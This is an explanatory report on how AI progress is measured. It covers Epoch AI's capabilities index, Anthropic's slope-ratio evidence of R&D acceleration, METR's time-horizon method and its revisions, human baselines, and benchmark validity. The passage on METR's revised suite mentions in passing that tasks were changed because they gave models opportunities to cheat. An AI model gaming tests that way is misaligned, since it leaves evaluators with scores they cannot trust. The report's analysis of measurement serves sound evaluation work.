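The amount of progress that a score gain represents depends on the curve assumed to link scores to capability. Suppose the best scores on one benchmark in three successive years are 50%, 73% and 88%. On the logistic curve that the ECI uses, both gains are worth one unit, so progress was steady. If capability rose in a straight line with the score, the gains would be 23 points and then 15, so progress would have slowed by about a third. On an S-curve that flattens more gradually at the top than at the bottom, the second gain would be about 14% bigger than the first. Lewis points out that a straight line fits Epoch AI's data about as well as the logistic curve does, so the fit gives no reason to prefer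 either.

School testing has the same difficulty. In vertical scaling, examiners link tests for different ages on a single scale to follow children's progress from year to year. Depending on the method, that progress seems to speed up or slow down as children go through school, and there is little evidence to show which method is right.

Lewis considers the choice of curve a fairly minor problem by itself. The ECI correlates at about 0.97 with a plain ranking of the same models, so other reasonable curves would give a similar picture. This is only limited reassurance, because a ranking is a poor measure of pace. If a developer releases a large improvement all at once, the top of the ranking moves up by one place, but if it releases the same improvement in 100 small steps, the top moves up by 100.

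A better defence is that one curve has to fit dozens of overlapping benchmarks at once, which restricts the possible distances much more than a single benchmark does. Data have settled a similar question in chess, where organisations replaced the bell-curve formula behind Elo ratings with the logistic one because weaker players were winning more often than the bell curve predicted. Lewis accepts that data can determine the distances in principle, but only if every benchmark's curve has the same shape apart from its position and steepness. If each benchmark can have its own rising curve, the data determine only the order. The AI scores that would best distinguish the curves, those near 0% and 100%, are also the noisiest.

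Evaluators could get true intervals by using only benchmarks with the same steepness, so that each unit multiplies a model's odds of a right answer by the same factor. But the scale would measure success at answering questions, which may not rise in proportion to skill. The best chess programs never lose to a human, so they are almost infinitely better on a scale of winning odds, though few people would describe their skill that way.

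### Tests that change with the models

The step about benchmark design matters most for claims of acceleration. Lewis examined the slopes in Epoch AI's data, which measure how sharply each benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Benchmarks released from 2024 onwards had slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as earlier ones, or about twice as steep without the statistical penalty that Epoch AI applies to extreme values. Many of the new benchmarks tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. These benchmarks were released around the same time as reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering and are especially good at such tasks.

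A change in the mix of tests can make an index of benchmark scores rise faster even if no skill improves any faster. Suppose models steadily gain 3 units a year in reasoning and 1 unit a year in everything else. An index that weights the two equally rises by 2 units a year. If new benchmarks shift all the weight to reasoning, the index then rises by 3 units a year.

The ECI and the time horizon both started rising faster in 2024. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes half the time. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, calculates it from its own set of tasks, but Lewis doubts that it independently confirms the speed-up in the ECI. METR's set combines very short software tasks with longer ones, and models reached the longer ones at about the time of the speed-up.

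Longer tasks tend to magnify small improvements. If a task has ten steps that must all succeed, raising the success rate on each step from 90% to 95% raises the rate for the whole task from about 35% to 60%. The two measures may therefore have accelerated together because both switched to tests that separate reasoning models more sharply.

Lewis calls the evidence for this explanation far from conclusive. Newer benchmarks may really be steeper, in which case the statistical model would account for it correctly. Older and harder benchmarks may also look flatter than they are because most tested models score near the top or bottom. Lewis did not recalculate the index with only older or only newer benchmarks, reasoning that the data would be too sparse to show whether the trend had changed. The 2024 acceleration could therefore be an artefact, but this has not been established.

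Some rescalings are more believable than others. The formula log₂(1 + *x*) in the first example was chosen only to remove the acceleration. Lewis agrees that capability is closer to being proportional to the ECI than to the ECI raised to the 250th power, and that people can often tell a large gap from a small one without a proper scale. But ruling out absurd scales still leaves many plausible ones, which is too imprecise to support a claim that progress has doubled.

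People's impressions do not always match the index either. Lewis cites *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which estimated that GPT-5's step up from GPT-4 was perhaps double GPT-4's own step up from GPT-3, although many people found the earlier step more impressive. The paper suggests that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the later step feel smaller, or that its data on the earliest models was too limited. Lewis thinks the step sizes came from the modelling assumptions and did not have to match people's impressions.

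### From capability units to hours

A unit of capability means little by itself, so *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* converts its scale into METR's time horizons. It used about 60% of the models that had both numbers to fit a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon, and kept the rest for checking. The result, with the time horizon *h* in minutes and capability *C* in the paper's own units, is

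$$h = e^{3.69\,C - 4.58}$$

In the fit, capability accounts for about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon (R² = 0.85). The formula gives time horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, 46 minutes for o1 and 3 hours for GPT-5. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's own estimates as 4 minutes, 40 minutes and 3 hours. Some of this agreement is to be expected, because the formula was fitted to METR's data.

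The combined scale predicted time horizons better than most single benchmarks did. GPQA Diamond had an R² of 0.75, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², so it predicted worse than guessing the average, even though METR's tasks involve a lot of software work.

According to the paper, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. The conversion turns this steady rise into exponential growth:

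$$e^{3.69 \times 0.55} \approx 7.6$$

Time horizons therefore grow by a factor of about 7.6 a year, doubling roughly every four months. The interval for the yearly gain corresponds to a factor of 5.3 to 11.8. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's data from 2026, puts recent growth at a factor of about 10 a year, up from about 3 before 2024.

Starting from GPT-5's level, the formula gives these values:

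| | Capability | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.65 | 3 hours |
| One year later | 3.20 | 23 hours |
| Two years later | 3.75 | 175 hours |

Both years bring the same gain on the capability scale, but in hours the second year's gain is 7.6 times the first year's. The same models therefore seem to improve steadily when plotted by capability and at a rapidly increasing rate when plotted in hours. On a scale of hours, "progress is twice as fast as last year" would be true even if the trend had not changed.

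Lewis shows how strange it is to treat hours as a measure of capability. METR estimated a time horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. If capability is proportional to hours, that 426-minute gain was a bigger advance than all earlier progress in AI. Measurements at this level are also very uncertain. As Lee points out, METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours because the model could solve some of the hardest tasks in the set. The low end is close to the estimate for Opus 4.5.

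Hours may still be the right unit for some purposes. Employers pay for labour by the hour, so a model that can do tasks twice as long could be worth about twice as much. Lewis finds that task length and value have been only loosely linked so far. While time horizons rose from about 1 hour to about 5, the effect of AI on programmers in METR's studies changed from a 20% slowdown to a speed-up of perhaps 20%, with many caveats.

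Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes a related objection to forecasts that extend the ECI trend and convert it into task lengths in hours. In OpenAI's data on its own research work, the length of tasks that AI completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than such forecasts implied.

### Anthropic's slope ratio

Anthropic uses the AECI, its internal version of the ECI, to check whether its models are improving faster than before. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the system card (technical report) for Claude Mythos Preview, the AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic combined this data with Epoch AI's public data, but few results connect the two, so an AECI of 155 is not equivalent to a public ECI of 155.

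To look for an acceleration, Anthropic plots the AECI against time, chooses a breakpoint and fits one straight line before it and another after it. The slope ratio compares the two:

$$\text{slope ratio} = \frac{\text{AECI points per year after the breakpoint}}{\text{AECI points per year before it}}$$

A ratio of two score differences depends on the spacing between scores, so it is meaningful only on an interval scale, where equal differences in score represent equal differences in what is measured. The scale's zero and unit don't affect the ratio. A ratio of 2 would still be 2 if Anthropic doubled every score or added 100 to it.

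Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and its system card gave different ratios for different breakpoints:

| Breakpoint | Points per year before | Points per year after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | about 4.3 |

The slope before the breakpoint hardly changes, but the slope after it more than doubles. Only two months separate Opus 4.6 from Mythos Preview, so the higher ratio, 4.3, depends heavily on the date of a single announcement. If Anthropic had announced the same model a month later, the ratio would have been roughly 2.9. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay on the jump, takes its title from the higher ratio, since two months at 4.3 times the usual pace equal more than eight ordinary months.

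A high ratio does not show what caused the jump either. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic attributing it to advances by human researchers. The people involved confirmed in interviews with the company that the AI models of the time had not helped them significantly. Anthropic called these interviews its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least substantiate publicly, because the details were sensitive.

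Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the earlier trend line. Anthropic's next model, Claude Opus 4.7, came out nine days after the Mythos Preview announcement and was only about 1 point above the line. The slope ratio uses only models that set a new record, so it excludes Opus 4.7 and doesn't show that a newer model stayed close to the old trend.

### METR's estimate for October 2026

From August to October 2026, METR staff studied Anthropic's internal records and interviewed about 15 employees. METR published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main statistical finding, that the AECI of Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR took this to mean that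 Anthropic had made about two years of progress, at the old pace, in one year.

METR's overall judgement was more cautious than that interval. In passages of the report reproduced by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but says that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not be surprising. The wider range makes sense because a confidence interval for a ratio of slopes, which describes how well straight lines fit a particular set of scores, does not normally cover the possibility that the scores are on the wrong scale.

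The earlier system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put the ratio at 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. These models also make it harder to attribute the acceleration to Mythos Preview alone. Mowshowitz notes that with only the public models, someone could argue that there was one jump and no other change of pace.

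A rough calculation supports the view that there was more than one jump. Anthropic reported a trend of 13.6 points a year with Opus 4.7. At that rate, a single jump of 5.8 points would raise a year's gain to 19.4 points, about 1.4 times the usual amount. That is less than METR's estimate of 1.9 and just below its interval. The comparison assumes that Anthropic did not change the scale much between April and October.

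METR may have overestimated the acceleration for several reasons it gives, including that the AECI concentrates on tasks whose results are easy to check and that Anthropic's early growth may have been unusually slow. A slow start inflates the ratio of later to earlier growth even if nothing unusual happens later. For example, if growth rose from 15 to 28.5 points a year, the ratio is 1.9, but if the normal early rate were 19 points a year, it would be 1.5. METR also gives reasons why it may have underestimated the acceleration, including evidence that AECI growth has sometimes understated the growth in real-world effects. That evidence is another reason to doubt that equal AECI gains have equal practical importance.

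Some of METR's evidence did not depend on the AECI. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. According to Infobae, METR considered this very weak evidence because people answered quickly and because a company does not speed up as much as its individual employees do. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, but with great uncertainty.

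Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but agreed with many of its conclusions.

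The size of the ratio has practical consequences, because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

### Epoch AI's competing curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) had already looked for an acceleration across the whole industry. It tested eight kinds of trend, from a single straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests and an index based on WeirdML. Epoch AI fitted each trend to the data up to a certain date, used it to predict the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated this. This is a fairer test than asking which curve best fits the past, because a flexible curve can fit random variation that does not continue.

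Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others, generally gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. But several smooth curves predicted almost as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. The conclusions also held when Epoch AI filled in values between releases so that frequent releases would not look like faster progress.

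WeirdML showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that this is because the test gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in recent training. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which makes a change hard to detect. Lewis sees the result as a hint that the acceleration elsewhere came from the mix of tests, since WeirdML is a single benchmark. Both explanations are consistent with the result. Epoch AI warns that the three accelerating measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train models on the results.

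Epoch AI found an acceleration that began with reasoning models in 2024, and METR found a further one that began in late 2025. METR's comparison period starts in March 2024, before reasoning models arrived, so it probably includes some months of slower growth. This may have raised METR's ratio somewhat.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that its framework can also detect rapid accelerations. All these methods are limited because a few years of record-setting models provide only a small number of data points.

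### Conclusions that survive a change of scale

Some score differences can be compared in size using only the order of the models. If a scale ranks o3 between GPT-4 and GPT-5, then GPT-5 is further from GPT-4 than from o3, because the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 includes the gap between o3 and GPT-5. The order can't show whether the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is larger than the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5, because neither step includes the other. The index and people's impressions differ on these two steps.

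The lag between two developers also doesn't depend on how the levels are numbered. If one developer's best model reaches a certain level in March and another's reaches it in September, the second developer is six months behind. Measuring the lag from release dates is safer than dividing a difference in score by an average yearly gain, because the division assumes that the scale has equal intervals.

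The same reasoning applies to the resources needed to reach a fixed level of performance. The claim "This model matches last year's best with a tenth of the computing power" requires only that the two models perform equally well. Lewis accepts such ratios, but points out that they do not make the new model ten times as capable when it uses as much computing power as the old one.

Hours and dollars have a true zero and equal units, so they can support claims about growth, as long as the claims are about hours or dollars themselves. Lewis considers economic measures the least bad summary of AI progress for this reason, among others. But economic measures can mislead in other ways. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate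 of 8 times in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic about 10 times, so combined growth sped up largely because Anthropic came to make up more of the total.

A sudden change of pace is also harder to remove by rescaling than a gradual one. If *f* is a smooth formula that converts the old scale to a new one, the speed on the new scale is

$$\frac{d}{dt} f(x) = f'(x)\,\frac{dx}{dt}$$

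The level *x* is the same just before and just after a sudden change in speed, so *f*′(*x*) is also the same and cancels out of the ratio of the two speeds. In the example with levels of 0, 1 and 3, suppose the level rose in a straight line between the yearly readings. On the log₂(1 + *x*) scale, the speed would be 0.72 units a year just before the second reading and 1.44 just after it, so it would still double at that moment even though the yearly gains on that scale are equal.

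Evaluators need frequent measurements to see such a break, and Epoch AI's results show that the available data barely distinguish a break from a smooth curve. The rule also fails if the scale itself bends at that level, for example because a new group of tests starts to determine scores there. Lewis suspects that such a bend explains the acceleration in 2024. To check whether one also explains Anthropic's acceleration since October 2025, an outsider would need to know which benchmarks separated the newest models and whether older models had taken them too, but most of those benchmarks are internal to Anthropic.

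## Human working time as an anchor

The ECI takes its zero and its unit from two AI models, so a gain of ten points means little to anyone who doesn't know those models. METR's time horizon uses a more familiar unit, the hours skilled people need for a task.

### From timed tasks to a curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with about 170 tasks. The shortest take people a few seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Others take a working day, such as making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. METR hires people to attempt the tasks, discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the remaining times. If three engineers need 30, 60 and 120 minutes and a fourth gives up, the task counts as 60 minutes long. An ordinary average would give 70 minutes, because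 it is more sensitive to one slow attempt.

The model then attempts every task several times (six, at present), and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Where a task has a graded score, success means reaching a level that METR sets by human performance. METR then fits this curve to the results:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is how long the task takes a human, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. σ is the same logistic function that the ECI uses. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and *p* is 50%, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon.

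Suppose a model has these results on five invented tasks:

| Human time | Successes in six attempts |
|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 5 |
| 30 minutes | 4 |
| 1 hour | 3 |
| 2 hours | 2 |
| 5 hours | 1 |

With natural logarithms and β = 1, the formula simplifies to *h*/(*h* + *t*), and *h* = 60 minutes fits all five results exactly. The 50% horizon is therefore one hour, and the 80% horizon is 15 minutes, because 60/(60 + 15) = 0.8. Real results scatter around the curve, but this fourfold difference is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

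The horizon describes how difficult tasks are, not how long a model can work alone. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them in parallel.

A model's chance of success can be well above or below 50% on individual tasks at its horizon. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Tasks that take people the same time can evidently differ a great deal in difficulty for a model.

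### What hours add to a percentage

GPT-2 has a time horizon of 2 seconds and o3 has one of roughly two hours, a difference that a percentage on a single test could hardly express. Human time also puts very different kinds of task on one scale, which is why *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) calls it a "common currency". Employers who have never heard of METR's tasks still have some idea of how much work a programmer can do in two hours.

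This scale bases a task's difficulty on how long people take to complete it, while the ECI estimates difficulty from the results of the other models that took the test. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, consider this outside anchor in human time the key idea of METR's chart, and point to an earlier parallel in the Lexile Framework, a scale for reading. The need to time people limits how much the scale can cover, whereas the ECI can combine dozens of benchmarks because it doesn't need human times.

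Human time is a useful anchor only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for models, which they generally are. In the original data, the logarithm of human time accounted for about 83% of the variation in models' average success rates. But Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of time, and found that it barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Outside that range the relationship was close to linear. Their model predicted held-out results better than METR's did.

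A model whose horizon goes from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore made a much smaller advance than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons grew tenfold. Much of the growth between GPT-4 and o1, from about 4 minutes to 40, fell in this flat stretch. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but their result gives another reason not to treat equal steps on METR's chart as equal gains in capability.

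### Whose hours

The people METR timed are professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. Most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can.

They also start with little knowledge of the project, which makes them much slower. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to fix a small set of real issues in METR's own code. The models' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but worse than the maintainers' times would have predicted. At those ratios, a task that takes a contractor two hours would take a maintainer 7 to 24 minutes. METR accepts this and advises readers to picture a new hire or a freelancer when they see "two hours".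 That definition is reasonable, but newspaper summaries that write "a human expert" leave it out.

On tasks longer than about a minute, only 286 of the 558 human attempts in the original study succeeded. Dropping the failures probably makes tasks look shorter than they are, since the slowest people are the most likely to give up. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), posted on LessWrong in November 2026, recalculated the horizons to account for the failed attempts, which raised them by 28–47%. If the human times were off by as much as people typically differ, the horizons would rise or fall by a factor of 2.3.

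Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. This is because an error that makes all the human times too long by the same factor also makes every model's horizon too long by that factor, so the ratio between an old model's horizon and a new one's stays the same. The trend is therefore more reliable than any single horizon, which is also METR's view.

This protection fails if the error differs between short and long tasks. Kwa and colleagues encountered this problem when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, where annotators estimated how long each task would take an engineer with a few hours' experience of the code. Horizons doubled about every 70 days on that benchmark, against 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. This is probably because the annotators underestimated the easiest tasks most, which made weak models' horizons too short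 and growth too fast. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR's own data may have a similar problem if stronger people worked on the harder tasks, and has asked METR for the data to test this.

Human times are least reliable for long tasks, because few people will spend days on a test and many of those who try will fail. METR had timed people on 6 of the 14 tasks of eight hours or more in the 2025 suite, and on 5 of 31 in its January 2026 successor. Across tasks of all lengths, Nguyen and Fithian found that 29% had a length based on an expert's estimate rather than on timed attempts.

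*BRIDGE* (2026) suggests predicting human times instead. It fits a latent difficulty scale to models' results, calibrates that scale on tasks with known human times, and then estimates times for tasks that nobody has timed. This would cost much less, and could provide human times for benchmarks that never had human testers. But the estimated length of a new task would then depend on how models do at it, which gives up part of what made human time attractive as an anchor.

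### The same models on a revised suite

METR published a new version of the suite, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026. According to METR (2026), it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed another 53, for reasons such as confusing descriptions, faulty scoring and opportunities for models to cheat. The total rose from 170 to 228. METR then re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of its 33 models. It left out some models because they were no longer available, and it left out GPT-2 and GPT-3 because they would have needed heavy changes to the scaffold.

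| Model | 50% horizon, 2025 suite | 50% horizon, version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

None of these models had changed. Most of the new estimates lay within the old margins of error, but they fell for the older models and rose for the newer ones, widening the gap. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 34 times as long as the later GPT-4's on the 2025 suite and 89 times as long on version 1.1.

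The doubling time since 2023 therefore fell from 165 days to 131, which raised the yearly growth factor from about 4.6 to about 6.9. For models from 2024 onwards, the doubling time fell from 109 days to 89. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but METR had to reuse the old estimates for the earliest models to calculate it.

METR had also changed its testing software, so it ran some models with both the old and the new software. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software on the old tasks, but on the new suite, each of the three models METR compared had nearly the same horizon with either software. METR attributes most of the change to the tasks and to random variation between runs. It thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which it calls a natural result of updating the pool without a rigid selection rule.

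The 131-day figure lies inside the 2025 suite's interval of 129 to 211 days. METR points out that this comparison is too lenient, because the interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, while the two suites share most of their tasks. A shift this large would be unacceptable in a thermometer's freezing point, but it may be tolerable for AI if anyone who quotes a horizon also names the suite version and compares models only within that version.

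Changes in statistical method have also altered the published horizons. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme values when fitting the curve. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones (METR, 2026). METR adds that as the suite saturates, results become more sensitive to statistical choices like this. Claude Opus 4.5 has now had published horizons of 289, 320 and 293 minutes.

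### The ceiling

To place a model on the curve, METR needs tasks that the model fails. In February 2026, METR described even the enlarged suite as "nearly saturated" (METR, 2026). Even after the March correction, the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein, quoted by Lee, called the measurement "extremely noisy".

Claude Mythos Preview was even harder to measure. In May, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version at "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task suite. The top of the interval is more than six times the bottom, a difference equivalent to almost a year of progress at one doubling every 131 days. The interval also extends well past the longest tasks in the suite, which take people about 30 hours.

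The curve from the worked example shows how much one result can change such estimates. Suppose the longest task takes people 20 hours, and a model succeeds on it four times out of six. With the slope held at β = 1, the model's horizon is 40 hours. One more success would raise it to 100 hours. Real estimates use many tasks, but when a model solves nearly all of them, the few it fails affect the estimate in the same way.

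In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objected to the claim that Mythos had "broken" the chart. He argued that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that the existing tasks leave plenty of room at 80% or 95%. He is right about the measurement, since Naam gives Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of 4 hours, which is well within the suite's range. An 80% horizon is also closer to what someone wants to know before handing over a job.

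METR replies that the 50% and 80% trends are very similar, and that success rates much higher than 80% are impractical to measure. In the worked example, the 99% horizon would be 36 seconds, so measuring it would require many very short tasks with precise human times. Faulty tasks would also matter far more, because no model could reach 99% if 2% of the tasks were impossible.

### The November 2026 update

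METR responded to the ceiling on 20 November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update presents results for newer public models and adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months.

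A week roughly matches the earlier trend. Starting from 16 hours for Mythos Preview in April and doubling every 3.6 months gives about 41 hours by early September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. This only weakly confirms the trend, because the 16-hour figure was uncertain and the task suite changed in between. Most of the human times in the new suite are also estimates, as Faisal notes. The scale now covers a wider range, but its upper end is anchored largely to experts' estimates of how long a task would take.

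METR also included work that calls for judgement and has no automatic check. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff rated the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, the staff considered none useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on the design task, while every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. But there are few such tasks, so it is hard to tell how fast models are improving at them.

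### Clean tasks and software tasks

One of the main complaints from METR's critics had been that the older tasks didn't require judgement. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the chart gives almost no information about whether AI will replace large numbers of knowledge workers. He bases part of his case on METR's own list of the tasks' features: a program can score every task, no task involves other agents, few require using a limited resource sparingly, and few punish a mistake severely. He also objects that the human times come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers.

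Kwa and colleagues tried to measure how much realism matters by rating their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent works. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both, with no sign of a plateau. This is evidence against the suggestion that progress is confined to tidy problems. It is less helpful for judging how well models perform on messy work, and a computer could still mark even the messiest tasks in the suite. METR acknowledges that success dropped substantially in later work when it judged the results as a whole instead of using automatic tests.

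METR's defence of its sample is weaker. The trend would hold if the people it hired were all too slow or too fast by the same factor, but a horizon in hours is only as reliable as the claim that these people are typical of some wider group. OpenAI's own records are also a reason not to apply the hours to other work, since *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a 46% success rate for the company's agents on research tasks of just two to four hours.

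METR openly acknowledges that the restriction to software is a limitation. It has found similar exponential trends at different levels in other fields, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. Marcus gives the example of watching a new two-hour film and discussing its plot sensibly. A model's 16-hour horizon on software is no guide to whether it could do this.

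### Exam averages, money and human levels on the ECI

Most human baselines are simpler than timed tasks. An evaluator gives the test to some experts and reports their average next to the models' scores, as with the 70% that specialists average on GPQA Diamond. This is cheap, and people and models answer the same questions. However, it gives only one reference point. It can show that a model scoring 85% has passed these specialists, but not how far ahead the model is. Timed tasks give many reference points, from tasks that take people seconds to tasks that take them days.

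How questions are selected can also bias the comparison between people and models. Kwa and colleagues note that the makers of some benchmarks, including HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam, kept questions that the best models at the time got wrong. This makes people look better relative to those models than they would on an unfiltered set, and the advantage shrinks with later models for reasons that have little to do with human performance.

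METR has also tried using money as an anchor. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes its "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. The first trial used a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR estimated that people spend about 16 hours, or $2,500, on each 1% gain in speed. The six AI models it tested had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. Unlike a pass-or-fail score, this measure has no built-in maximum, because training can always be made faster. But METR based the human cost on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates of the effort involved, and it calls the figure very uncertain.

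Human levels are hard to mark on the ECI because a person's position would depend on the benchmark used to calculate it. They would be the most convenient anchor, because readers could see when models passed an average adult or a specialist. On the ECI's curve, a person who solved 95% of the ARC-AGI puzzles would have an ECI of about 159. One who solved 98% would be at about 164, ahead of the 162.5 that Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5, the leading model in June 2026. The same person might do no better than guessing on GPQA Diamond, and after the correction for guessing, the curve would put them below every model that scores above chance on that benchmark.

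A line labelled "human expert" on the single ECI scale would therefore depend mostly on which benchmarks the experts had taken. Splitting performance into four abilities, as the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's study does, reduces this problem but leaves no single scale on which to draw the line.

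## Whether a benchmark measures what its name says

BBQ is a benchmark for social bias. In one item, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must answer who is strong. The right answer is "not answerable", because nothing in the text indicates which of them is. A model that picks John may be applying a stereotype, or it may just reason badly. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) found in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* that model rankings by BBQ accuracy are more like rankings on reasoning tests than rankings on other bias tests. Yet BBQ accuracy was the only bias score they found in the release reports for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

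If evaluators ran BBQ many times and got almost the same accuracy each time, the test would be reliable. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading the score as a measure of the intended concept, in this case bias. More questions and runs make a score more reliable, but they don't change whether the test measures bias or reasoning.

Low reliability can, however, make a valid test look invalid. Researchers often check validity by asking whether two tests of the same construct agree, and noise weakens the agreement:

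$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{R_A R_B}$$

Here *r* is the correlation between the two tests, and *R* is the share of the variation in each test's scores that is not noise. If two tests measure exactly the same thing and *R* is 0.7 for both, their scores will correlate at only 0.7.

### One score, several claims

Whether a score is valid depends on what someone concludes from it. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) quotes the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl, who wrote in 1955, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

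The paper applies this to three claims that people might base on a high GPQA score:

1. The model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry.
2. It can answer graduate-level questions in specialised scientific fields.
3. It has general reasoning abilities that go beyond human specialisms.

The first claim is about the same kind of performance that the test measured, so it mainly needs evidence that the questions cover the three subjects well and that the result holds in other settings. The second claim extends beyond multiple-choice questions, and a model that can pick the right option may not be able to produce the answer without seeing the options. The third claim is about a construct, not just performance on questions, so it needs much more evidence than a GPQA score provides. A score that fails to support the third claim can still be good evidence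 for the first.

### Content, structure, agreement and separation

Salaudeen and colleagues borrow from psychology several kinds of evidence that a test measures what it claims to. Content evidence shows that the questions cover the ability being tested. AIME, the mathematics competition, forbids calculators, so its problem writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable. *Measuring what matters* points out that a good AIME score therefore doesn't show that a model can handle larger numbers.

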